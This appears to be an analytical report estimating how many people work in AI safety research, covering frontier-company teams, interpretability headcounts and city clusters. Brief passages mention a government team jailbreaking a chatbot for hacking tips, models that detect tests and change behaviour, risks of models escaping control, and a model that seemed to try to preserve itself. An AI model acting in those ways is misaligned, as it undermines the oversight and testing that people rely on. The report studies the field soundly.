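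This trend is weak evidence because McAleese gave wide ranges for all three companies in 2022. If the errors in those estimates are independent, the combined range is roughly 30 to 110 people. The 2025 figure is inside that range, so the companies' safety teams could have nearly tripled or shrunk by a quarter. Their share fell partly because McAleese's second list was more complete.

### Safety staff as a share of the workforce

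A percentage such as 3.4% goes out of date quickly when a company is hiring thousands of people. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to figures from the registration filing for its stock market listing, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

If Anthropic grew at a steady rate between those dates, it had about 2,000 employees when McAleese counted 40 safety researchers there, or about 2% of its staff. A year later, the same 40 people would be less than 1% of the staff, and the team would have needed nearly 110 people to keep its share.

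Anthropic's growth also affects Olson's percentage. On the same assumption, the company had about 3,100 employees in March 2026 and added 2,200 by the end of September. If the four companies had hired nobody else and their safety staff had stayed at 373, the safety share would have fallen from 3.4% to about 2.8%. Mentat adds that OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its headcount during 2026, which would lower the share further unless the safety teams grew too.

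The percentage of a company's staff who work on safety can fall even if its ratio of capabilities to safety staff stays the same, because many of the new employees sell the product. The research group Epoch AI analyzed job adverts and found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Many of the added roles were technical jobs helping customers use AI.

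Olson contrasts the spending on safety roles with the money going into more powerful systems, so her argument is about the ratio of safety researchers to people who make the models more capable. Safety researchers as a percentage of all employees doesn't measure that ratio, because the employees also include lawyers, recruiters and account managers.

Staff also account for only part of the companies' spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure. Some of the computing goes to serving customers, but experiments on large models also need a lot of it. Two safety teams with the same headcount of 40 could do very different amounts of research if one had ten times the computing power of the other.

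### Safety's share of published research

A company's publications are another measure of how much of its effort goes to safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

Finke gave the titles to Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, and asked for the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability, so a title rated 60% likely to be about safety counted as a safety publication. For each company, he then fitted a line of connected straight segments to estimate how the chance of a publication being about safety had changed over time.

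Safety's share of posts had clearly fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI, and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. These results went against the companies' reputations among people Finke knows, who generally rank Anthropic above the other two. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI by their latest publications alone might rank them equally.

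He was cautious about these results. The companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and he described the study as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to what he wanted to know. The samples are very small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one would change an average year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. The change would be about 6 points for Anthropic and just over 1 for Google DeepMind.

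The most serious objection came from a commenter who noticed that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment website, which Finke's program had not searched. If 8 of the 20 posts on the main site in a hypothetical year were about safety, adding 10 safety posts from the other site would raise the share from 40% to 60%. Finke agreed that he would need to produce a second version that included the missing posts. Until somebody does, the decline at Anthropic could just reflect a change in where its researchers post.

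The figures for Google DeepMind have the opposite problem. Another commenter pointed out that the company does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini language models and can publish it freely. Those papers lower safety's share even if the company divides its language model work the same way the other companies do. Finke thought the companies were hard to compare, because adding a paper to an index is a much smaller step than featuring a post on a company's website.

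The same commenter argued that no collection of publications could answer Finke's question. Frontier companies rarely share research that makes their best models more capable, but many still publish safety work, including commercially useful work. Their public output therefore makes safety look like a larger part of their research than it is. Finke had expected successful capabilities results to appear after a delay of perhaps six months, but the commenter said that most are never published.

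This is a good reason to use staff counts to compare safety with capabilities, despite their problems. Finke suggested weighting publications by their number of authors, which would bring his measure closer to a count of people but would still leave out everyone whose work stays secret.

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades the companies in its AI Safety Index, which Finke considers a much better version of what he attempted. According to Mentat, all four companies in Olson's count scored poorly on existential safety in the index.

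One commenter thought the exercise was unlikely to matter because no company is doing safety work that could prevent human extinction. The commenter also thought the world would be slightly safer if the companies had no safety teams, since it would then be easier to campaign to shut the companies down. Someone with this view would put the companies' contribution to alignment at zero whichever count they used. This is stricter than the position of Nguyen and Barnett, who included parts of Google DeepMind.

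### How concentrated the field is

The field appears much more concentrated with Olson's company total than with the other. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 85 of 604 technical FTEs at the three companies, or 14%. Replacing those 85 with Olson's total of 373 for four companies raises the field to 892 people (604 − 85 + 373) and the companies' share to 42%.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each employer's share of the workforce and adding up the squares. The inverse of that sum is the effective number of employers:

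N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where s₁ is the first employer's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. If four employers have 25% each, the squares add up to 0.25 and N is 4. If one employer has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the squares add up to 0.52 and N is only 1.9, because most people work in the same place.

Neither McAleese nor Olson made this calculation, but their figures allow it. Squaring the FTE count in each of the 66 active rows of McAleese's technical list and adding the results gives 11,816. Dividing that by the square of the total, 604, gives 0.032, so the field is as concentrated as one with about 31 equal employers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with 50 FTEs, contributes the most to the sum.

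To use Olson's total, we have to guess how it divides among the companies. If OpenAI has 200 people, xAI has three, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have 85 each, the effective number of employers falls to about 13. OpenAI alone contributes 63% of the sum of squares. If the 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were split less evenly, the result could fall to about 10. Dividing Olson's total equally among the three larger companies would raise it to between 14 and 15.

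But this comparison is unfair to the companies' competitors. It counts every kind of safety role at the companies and only technical staff everywhere else. If Olson's total includes policy work, the rest of the field should include it too. Adding McAleese's non-technical list, and treating an organisation that appears on both lists as one employer, gives a more consistent picture:

| Who is counted | Total staff | Share at the four companies | Effective number of employers |
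|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical list | 604 | 14% | 31 |
| Technical list, with Olson's company total | 892 | 42% | 13 |
| McAleese's technical and non-technical lists | 1,093 | 10% | 48 |
| Both lists, with Olson's company total | 1,361 | 27% | 24 |

The last row is the fairest use of Olson's figure, though it may still overstate the companies' share. Many technology companies and public bodies employ people whose jobs resemble trust and safety, but McAleese's lists include few of them.

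For technical research, the 14% could be too low if McAleese missed many researchers inside the companies, or too high if most of the people he missed are academics. Allowing for organisations missing from his list raised his total to between 740 and 920 FTEs. If none of the additional people work at these companies, the companies' share drops to between 9% and 11%. The same correction reduces the 42% to between 31% and 36%.

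Concentration matters to researchers partly because an employer can decide what they work on and what they may publish. Finke writes that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind say they have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish than researchers elsewhere. OpenAI employs 2% of the field on McAleese's technical list, so by that count a change in its publication rules would affect few people. Its share rises to 22% if Olson's total replaces McAleese's company rows, and the same change could then noticeably reduce what everyone else can read.

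### How quickly company teams change

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up or reorganised teams that work on long-term risks. In 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of AGI (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) had left the company. McAleese's lower figure for OpenAI in 2025 is consistent with these departures, but his estimates are too rough to confirm them.

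The company also closed a team that advised on readiness for AGI, and in February 2026 it dissolved its Mission Alignment team. The Mission Alignment team mainly explained the company's aims to employees and the public, so closing it would have barely changed the number of alignment researchers.

In the most recent case, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed severe risks, such as escaping control and breaking into other companies' systems, and planned how to reduce them. A Chinese summary of the report, IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), says that OpenAI divided the work by subject, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, and gave it to existing teams. OpenAI denied the report and said that the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness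 team* (2026).

The dispute shows how counting by team can go wrong. If a company dissolved a safety team and 15 of its members moved to product teams but kept testing models for the same dangers, McAleese's total would fall by 15 even though the field had lost nobody. Counting individual jobs would avoid this error, provided the counter could still recognise those jobs as safety work.

A count taken from a company's website could instead be too high, because the company could keep a team's name and leadership while moving its members to other projects.

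Senior people move often enough to affect small teams. According to IT之家, OpenAI's head of safety, head of ethics and chief futurist all left in the months before the Preparedness report. The Preparedness team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February 2026 and was due to move to studying the effects of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

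Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four prominent employees also left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page resignation letter warning that the world was in peril. The employees' reasons varied, but Tech Brew saw ethical concerns as the common theme.

Moves between companies, such as Scandinaro's from Anthropic to OpenAI, change each company's figure but not the size of the field. Two years earlier, researchers seemed more likely to move in the other direction. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that growing distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping Anthropic recruit. If a counter checks the companies on different dates, someone who changes jobs between those dates can easily be counted twice or not at all.

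Departures from the field are more serious when the person is senior. If someone who mentors four junior researchers leaves and nobody can take over the supervision, the work of five people suffers, even though the headcount falls by only one.

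## How many people work on interpretability

Probably between 100 and 250 people work full time on interpretability, and 175 is a reasonable guess for late 2026. About half work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. Of these three, only Anthropic seems to have published the size of its interpretability team, and its figure is from April 2024. The rest of the estimate relies on outsiders' counts, author lists and guesswork.

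### One label per organisation

McAleese's 2025 list of technical safety organisations gives each one a single research category. The ten labelled "interpretability" have 122 FTEs, a fifth of everyone on the list: 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire, 15 at the nonprofit Transluce, 12 in David Bau's group at Northeastern University, 8 at the research group Timaeus, and 18 across five smaller organisations.

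This estimate is too high in one way, because it counts all of Anthropic's safety researchers as interpretability researchers. Anthropic has a separate alignment team, which has 50 publications on the company's research page, compared with 35 for the interpretability team. If McAleese's 40 people were divided in the same proportion, about 16 would work on interpretability. But the interpretability team already had 17 members in April 2024 and was hiring, so 40 was probably too low for the two teams together.

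The total is also too low because it leaves out interpretability researchers at organisations with other labels. McAleese put Google DeepMind under "misc technical AI safety research" and OpenAI under "LLM safety", so neither company adds anyone to the 122. *Stefan Heimersheim*, a staff profile from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a researcher who did foundational interpretability work at Apollo Research, moved to FAR.AI, and left for Google DeepMind in February 2026. None of the three has the interpretability label, so a count based on labels would miss Heimersheim at each of them.

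These labelling errors make it hard to tell how many of the 604 people in McAleese's technical safety total work on interpretability, but they don't affect the total.

### Estimating the size of each team

The best published figure comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), in which Chris Olah and four colleagues estimated that there were "perhaps 50" full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out the step-by-step computations inside a neural network. Anthropic's team held 17 of them. It had hired 10 people during 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025.

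One more year of hiring at the 2023 rate would have brought the team to 27 people. If it had kept adding 10 people a year until December 2026, it would have about 44. Olah has advertised for about ten research engineers, according to Traders Union's *Christopher Olah seeks research engineers for interpretability team at Anthropic*, and filling those jobs would bring the total to about 54. A range of 25 to 55 is therefore plausible, but the true figure could be higher. Anthropic's workforce has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, and if the interpretability team had kept pace, it would have nearly 100 people.

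Google DeepMind's interpretability team had at least about seven members around 2025. This estimate comes from a progress post by Smith and others on the team, which has eight authors, including Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety team and isn't counted here. Some members may not have contributed to the post. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes interpretability as one of seven research areas of the company's main team on existential risk, but doesn't give the number of people working on each.

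Neel Nanda, who leads the team that wrote the progress post, told 80,000 Hours that Been Kim runs another interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Kim helped lead a study that searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system, for concepts human players didn't have, and taught them to grandmasters. Nanda describes this as very different from most mechanistic interpretability, so Anthropic's estimate of 50 may have excluded work like it. A guess for the whole company, including Kim's team, is 10 to 25 people.

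OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many interpretability researchers it has. McAleese put the company's total at 15 safety researchers of all kinds, so 5 to 15 interpretability researchers is a guess, and the upper limit is weak.

Goodfire's size is easier to find, but many of its employees aren't researchers. In mid-2026 the job-data site TrueUp listed 40 employees and 23 openings. At least 13 of those openings were in marketing, sales, business operations, recruitment or personnel. Another job site, Simplify, lists the company as having 51 to 200 employees and showed 29 openings in November 2026. If Goodfire has 40 to 60 employees and half to two thirds of them do research, it has 20 to 40 researchers.

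The number of researchers at universities is the hardest to estimate. McAleese lists 12 people in Bau's group and 5 in Max Tegmark's group at MIT, but leaves out others, such as Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University. A total of 60 academic researchers would require about eleven more groups of four people. There could easily be that many, particularly if PhD students count.

The table puts these figures together. Every low and high estimate is a guess, including those that start from a published number.

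| Employer | Evidence | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 people, by its own count, April 2024 | 25 | 55 |
| Google DeepMind | eight authors on a team post, about 2025, plus a second team | 10 | 25 |
| OpenAI | none specific to interpretability | 5 | 15 |
| Goodfire | 29 FTEs, McAleese, September 2025; 40 employees, TrueUp, mid-2026 | 20 | 40 |
| Transluce | 15 FTEs, McAleese, September 2025 | 10 | 15 |
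| University groups | 17 FTEs in two groups, McAleese, September 2025 | 15 | 60 |
| Other organisations | 21 FTEs at five organisations, McAleese, September 2025 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | | 105 | 250 |

The last row before the total covers Timaeus, Tilde, Guide Labs, Simplex and Decode Research. Its high estimate allows for about 20 more people at places such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI.

The midpoints of the ranges add up to about 175. If the errors in the rows were independent, the total would probably be between 145 and 210, but they probably aren't, as with McAleese's 2022 list, so the wider range is safer. If they were independent, the university row would account for half of the uncertainty and Anthropic for about a fifth. A careful count of PhD students would therefore improve the estimate more than exact figures from every company.

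### Dependence on a few teams

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire employ 52% of the people in the low estimate and 48% in the high one. Their share is similar in both because each company's range is proportionally about as wide as the range for the total. A large error in the estimate for one company would change that share. If Anthropic's team had grown as fast as its workforce, the central estimate of the total would rise from about 175 to 230, and Anthropic alone would employ two fifths of the field.

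Interpretability researchers are much more concentrated in a few organisations than technical safety researchers as a whole. The effective number of employers is about five for McAleese's ten interpretability organisations and 31 for his full technical list. The interpretability figure rises to nine if we use the midpoints in the table instead and assume that the remaining people work in groups of about four.

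A change of priorities at one or two of these employers can therefore change what much of the field does, and both of the large companies have recently changed direction. Google DeepMind moved its mechanistic interpretability team away from reverse-engineering models completely. The team now picks practical safety problems and tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It acknowledges that this includes much work outside mechanistic interpretability.

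Before the change, the team had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into many features that people may be able to interpret. According to Shah and Farquhar, the team tried to use them on practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. One newer kind of work is "model forensics", or investigating why a model behaved suspiciously. In one case, the researchers found that ambiguous instructions explained why a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself.

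Anthropic's team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work, but over the past year it has given more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes looking for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

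Whether all these people still work on interpretability depends on how strictly one defines it. A strict definition would exclude explaining a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning, because that doesn't use the model's internal computations. If the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind spent half their time on such work, a strict count would be about 30 FTEs lower. The real reduction is probably smaller because many investigations, according to Lindsey, depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and finding that out often requires looking inside it.

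It is harder to decide whether work on probes counts as interpretability. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect one thing, such as whether a user's request is harmful. It can do this without anyone understanding how the model represents the request. Google DeepMind addressed this objection when it advertised for an applied interpretability group, saying it didn't want to limit itself to any one definition. The group was to start with two people, the new recruit and Arthur Conmy, who would run it. The recruit would spend about half their time on new research and half putting existing methods into practice, so a count of research FTEs might include only half of that job.

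### Attendees, trainees and authors

Many more people take part in interpretability research than do it full time. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the field's workshop at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. That is more than three times the central estimate of full-time staff. It was the second such workshop, after one at ICML in 2024, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a third for ICML 2026.

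Attendance measures interest more than employment. A researcher presenting other work at NeurIPS can spend an afternoon at the workshop, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno point out that anyone who has trained or used a neural network has probably wondered how it works. The figure of 600 also doesn't show how quickly interest is growing without comparable figures for 2024 and 2026.

Submitting a paper takes more commitment, but it doesn't require a full-time job in interpretability. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) accepted both four-page and nine-page papers, welcomed work already under review for the main conference, and took a deliberately broad view of what would advance the field. A student could turn a few months' work into a short paper and then move to another subject.

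Outsiders can also do this research fairly cheaply. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its open model Gemma 3, so that outsiders could study the model. DeepMind's safety team has also advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, on interpretability and other subjects. If each had three outside authors, and nobody worked on more than one, that would be over 200 people, several times the size of the team.

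Few newcomers end up in the largest teams, judging by Nanda's trainees. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda has mentored 50 junior researchers and that seven of them (14%) now work at major AI companies. Others may have joined start-ups or nonprofits or started a PhD. *Neel Nanda*, a profile on the website of the training programme MATS, also gives him about 50 alumni.

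Anthropic has made full-time job offers to a larger share of its fellows, between 25% and 50% of those in earlier groups. The programme covers all of the company's safety research, so the figure for interpretability could be quite different.

Trainees also add few FTEs while they are training. If each of Nanda's 50 trainees worked full time for three months, together they supplied 12.5 years of labour, an average of about three FTEs over the four years in which he mentored them.

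Counts of authors grow much larger than counts of staff because they still include people who have left the field. Suppose 150 new students and fellows each year help write one interpretability paper each, and a fifth of them stay in the field. After five years, 600 people will have published once and left. A literature search would still find all 600, though none would be listed on staff pages. Roytburg and Miller found a similar pattern among people who had written safety papers.

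Even in a current paper, a researcher's affiliation doesn't show whether they have a permanent job there. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists Anthropic as the affiliation for both researchers, but Shone did the work as a fellow.

The difference between taking part and working full time also explains the looser public estimates. In 2025, Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that Nanda had helped the field grow from a small effort to one with "hundreds of people contributing". In another interview, Wiblin put the number at "potentially hundreds", up from probably a handful five years earlier. Both descriptions would fit either 175 full-time staff or 80 staff and several hundred students equally well.

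### Where the growth came from

If the field had 50 full-time positions in April 2024 and has 175 now, it has grown by about 60% a year, at least twice the rate for technical safety as a whole. However, Anthropic's estimate of 50 covered only mechanistic interpretability, while the 175 includes Kim's team and others with different approaches. If the wider field already had 80 people in April 2024, it has grown by about 34% a year.

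New organisations are the largest traceable source of the increase. Six of the ten interpretability organisations on McAleese's list opened in 2024, and they have 57 of the 122 FTEs. Of those 57, 44 are at Goodfire and Transluce. Anthropic's team has added 8 to 38 people since April 2024, based on the estimates above. University groups may have grown just as much, but nobody has published a count of them from 2024.

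Investors have paid for much of Goodfire's expansion. The company raised $150 million in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

Goodfire grew partly by hiring people away from other employers. It says that its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as professors on leave. Someone counting researchers could mistakenly count those professors twice, at their universities and at Goodfire.

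A takeover could change the distribution even more abruptly. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Based on the table's midpoints, the purchase would raise the combined share of interpretability researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from 38% to 55%.

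## How many live in the San Francisco Bay Area and London

About 45% of technical AI safety researchers work in the San Francisco Bay Area and about 20% work in London. Applied to McAleese's 2025 list, those shares give roughly 270 full-time equivalents in the Bay Area and 120 in London. If the field has grown by 21 to 30% a year since then, the figures for December 2026 are about 340 to 370 in the Bay Area and 150 to 170 in London.

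Nobody seems to have published a count by city. We calculated these shares by placing each organisation on McAleese's list at its main office, so they are only a rough guide to where the researchers live.

### Surveys and job boards

Most surveys and job-board studies don't report which city researchers are in. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS (2026) asked its alumni what kind of organisation they worked for. It received 123 replies, but the published results don't give locations. MATS also warns that mostly engaged and successful alumni replied. Surveys of effective altruists ask where people live, but most effective altruists don't work on AI safety.

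In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek (2026) analysed three years of adverts from the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Zurek sorted them by skill and type of employer, not by city, but the UK's AI Security Institute, in London, placed 215 of them and Anthropic, in San Francisco, placed 253. Adverts are an imperfect measure of hiring, since one can cover several jobs and an employer can post the same job twice. Many of these jobs also weren't in technical research. About 39% of the Institute's adverts, for example, asked for policy skills.

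80,000 Hours also tags its featured employers by region, and an employer can have several tags. Of the 47 entries under AI safety and policy, roughly half are tagged for the US West Coast, a third for the East Coast, a quarter for the UK and none for Asia. This tally counts a ten-person nonprofit the same as OpenAI, and it includes only employers that an English-language careers service knows and recommends.

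The LessWrong post *There should be more AI safety hubs* places most of the field's talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. It gives no numbers, and it seems to include policy work, which would explain why Washington is on the list.

### The 2025 list by city

The corrected table in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* has 66 active entries, 47 of which have a reasonably clear location. University groups are easy to place, and the tags from 80,000 Hours help place many of the others.

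| Place | FTEs | Share | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 269 | 45% | Anthropic 40, METR 31, Goodfire 29, MATS 20, Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, Constellation 18, FAR.AI 15, OpenAI 15, Transluce 15, CHAI 10, Redwood Research 10, Jacob Steinhardt's group 9, Center for AI Safety 5, Dawn Song's group 5, Meta 5, Tilde 5, Alignment Research Center 4, Guide Labs 4, Softmax 3, Truthful AI 3, Virtue AI 3 |
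| London | 120 | 20% | AI Security Institute 50, Google DeepMind 30, Apollo Research 19, Conjecture 10, London Initiative for Safe AI 10, ARIA 1 |
| Boston area | 33 | 5% | David Bau's group 12, MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group 10, a Harvard student team 5, Max Tegmark's group 5, Stephen Byrnes 1 |
| Oxford and Cambridge | 21 | 3% | David Krueger's group 15, Geodesic 4, Aligned AI 2 |
| Rest of the United States | 33 | 5% | Sharon Li's group 10, Vincent Conitzer's group 8, He He's group 4, Scott Niekum's group 4, Gray Swan AI 3, Shi Feng's group 3, Roman Yampolskiy 1 |
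| Other countries | 33 | 5% | LawZero 10, Yaodong Yang's group 10, ACS 5, GoodAI 5, Lakera 3 |
| Remote | 40 | 7% | Apart Research 30, Eleuther AI 5, Epoch AI 5 |
| Uncertain | 55 | 9% | 16 small organisations |

The uncertain entries are Timaeus (8 FTEs); Palisade Research and Realm Labs (6 each); Dovetail Research and PIBBSS (5 each); Aether, Cadenza Labs, CaML, Contramont Research and the Meaning Alignment Institute (3 each); CORAL, Decode Research, Formation Research and Simplex (2 each); and Luthien and Orthogonal (1 each). Some have staff in several cities. For example, 80,000 Hours tags Palisade as remote and as present on both US coasts.

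### Testing the result

Several of these placements are debatable, and some of McAleese's staff figures are probably wrong. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Total FTEs | Bay Area | London | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 604 | 45% | 20% | 64% |
| Half of Google DeepMind's safety staff are in California | 604 | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Half the staff of METR, FAR.AI and the Alignment Research Center work elsewhere | 604 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
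| All the uncertain entries are in the Bay Area | 604 | 54% | 20% | 74% |
| The AI Security Institute has 100 technical staff | 654 | 41% | 26% | 67% |
| Olson's higher total for the frontier companies is right | 892 | 56% | 20% | 76% |
| McAleese missed 316 people, all at universities | 920 | 41% | 13% | 54% |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but also employs safety researchers in California. Splitting its 30 FTEs evenly between London and the Bay Area moves 15 of them from one area's count to the other's and leaves the combined share unchanged.

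The remote staff are a bigger problem for the Bay Area figure. 80,000 Hours tags METR, FAR.AI and the Alignment Research Center as both remote and West Coast employers. Together they have 50 FTEs. The Bay Area's share would fall to 36% if none of those staff lived there.

Using Olson's company total changes the Bay Area's share the most, mainly because her figure for OpenAI is much higher. The resulting 56% assumes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have 85 safety staff each, and that all of DeepMind's are in London. Olson probably counted people outside research, so 56% is better read as the Bay Area's share when the companies' wider safety staff are included.

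The last row uses the upper end of the earlier range for the field's true size. It assumes that the missing people are all academics, distributed like those already on the list. About a third of the listed academics are at Berkeley or Stanford, and none are in London. London has several large universities, so its real share of academics can't be zero, and the 13% for London is almost certainly too low.

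Estimates based on employers' addresses can also put researchers in the wrong city. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research centre, has hosted remote workers from Anthropic, the University of Edinburgh and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Such an estimate would place them in San Francisco, Edinburgh and Montreal.

### The Bay Area and London as places to work

The Bay Area cluster consists mostly of companies and nonprofits, while the largest employer in London is the government.

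| Type of employer | Bay Area FTEs | London FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 104 | 40 |
| Nonprofits and training programmes | 121 | 29 |
| Universities | 44 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 51 |
| Total | 269 | 120 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Goodfire are in San Francisco. Much of the rest of the Bay Area cluster, including METR, Redwood Research and three university groups, is in Berkeley. Stanford has another 20 FTEs.

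Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, gives researchers from different organisations a place to work together. McAleese estimates that it has 18 staff of its own, and most of the people who use its offices are counted under other entries on the list. 80,000 Hours showed 15 openings at Constellation and 17 at FAR.AI, about as many as the technical FTEs McAleese lists for the two. Some of those jobs will be in operations or events, but with this much hiring, the 2025 figures are probably already out of date.

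London has far fewer employers to choose from, with an effective number of between three and four, compared with about 13 for the Bay Area. The AI Security Institute, a government body, provides 42% of London's FTEs, whereas Anthropic, the largest Bay Area employer on the list, provides 15%. A budget cut at the Institute could therefore shrink the London cluster drastically.

Sources disagree on the size of the AI Security Institute. The Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, additional staff in policy, operations and strategy, and a budget of £66 million a year. But The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the whole organisation at roughly 100 employees. McAleese lists 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff. The newspaper may have mistaken the number of technical staff for the total, or the Institute may use "technical" loosely.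 Either way, McAleese's count of 50 is probably too low by now.

In May 2026, The New York Times visited the Institute, which is in a government building on Parliament Square. One team tries to bypass the safeguards companies put on their models, and took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Institute also studies whether models detect tests and change their behaviour in response. Its employees came from universities, technology companies and British intelligence agencies. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some described the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay permanently.

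The £66 million Britain spends on this work is about $88 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used. That is almost nine times the roughly $10 million that the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive in 2026.

LISA's role in London is similar to Constellation's in Berkeley. It opened in September 2023, according to *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, and its first tenants included Apollo Research, which looks for deception in advanced models, and the start-up Leap Labs. It also hosted ARENA, which trains people for technical safety jobs, and an extension of the MATS programme. LISA later listed several more fellowships among its residents.

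This arrangement makes double counting easy. Apollo's staff have their own row on McAleese's list, and someone on the MATS extension could appear under MATS, LISA or both. Without MATS, Constellation and LISA, the Bay Area has 42% of the remaining 556 FTEs and London has 20%, so any double counting involving these three has little effect on the shares.

### Smaller centres

Boston is the third-largest cluster, with 33 FTEs on McAleese's list. *There should be more AI safety hubs* gives it only an honourable mention, behind Oxford and Washington. McAleese lists two people in Oxford and three in Washington. Oxford had more before its Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and Washington's safety jobs are mainly in policy.

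Nearly all American researchers outside the Bay Area, including those in Boston, work at universities. The Bay Area has 42% of the 106 FTEs at American universities, compared with 98% of the 229 FTEs at other American employers with a clear location. The exceptions are Gray Swan AI in Pittsburgh and Stephen Byrnes, who works alone. Someone who wants a technical safety job in the United States outside a university will therefore have very few options without moving to California or working remotely.

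The academic share would probably be similar for AI research in general. CSET's *AI Hubs in the United States*, an older map of AI jobs and degree programmes, places 53% of the top university programmes in the eastern half of the country and 27% in the western half.

LawZero, in Montreal, has 10 FTEs, and two organisations in Prague have five each. The New York Times reports that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed government institutes similar to Britain's. None of these seven institutes is on McAleese's technical list. Many may be small or focus on policy, but if they averaged ten technical staff each, they would add 70 people outside the two main clusters.

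*AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, by Caleb Price, who founded a safety hub in Lisbon, describes a map of AI safety communities that shows few groups in much of the world. The map has seven communities in Africa, fewer than in the Netherlands, and only three of the seven have their own website. It has two in the Arabic-speaking world. It has none in seven European Union countries or in South Korea, even though South Korea produces many of the memory chips that AI depends on.

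These communities range from staffed offices to chat groups (the one in Jakarta is a WhatsApp group), so the map is a poor guide to the number of full-time researchers. The map also includes only groups that somebody has added.

### What the lists miss in China

China is the largest known gap. The one Chinese group on McAleese's technical list accounts for 1.7% of the FTEs, while his non-technical list has four Chinese organisations with a total of 35 people. A country with so many AI engineers is unlikely to have more than three times as many people working on AI safety policy as on the technical side, so McAleese probably missed most of the technical groups, as the CHAI researcher who criticised his count had suggested.

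ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* examined about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. American authors contributed to 40% of them, European authors to 19% and Chinese authors to 12%. Among the most-cited tenth of the articles, American authors contributed to 58% and Chinese authors to 20%.

McAleese's list has 10 FTEs in China. If 12% of technical safety staff were there instead, China would have about 81 FTEs and the field would have 675 people. The Bay Area's share would then fall to 40% and London's to 18%.

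This estimate could be wrong in either direction. ETO left out articles published only in Chinese, so the true Chinese share of publications may be higher. ETO's definition of safety also includes subjects such as gender bias and algorithmic fairness, which McAleese's list mostly excludes, and Chinese researchers may do more of one kind of research than the other. ETO found that Chinese authors were less common in safety research than in AI research as a whole, so their absence from McAleese's list exaggerates a real difference.

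### Compared with AI jobs in general

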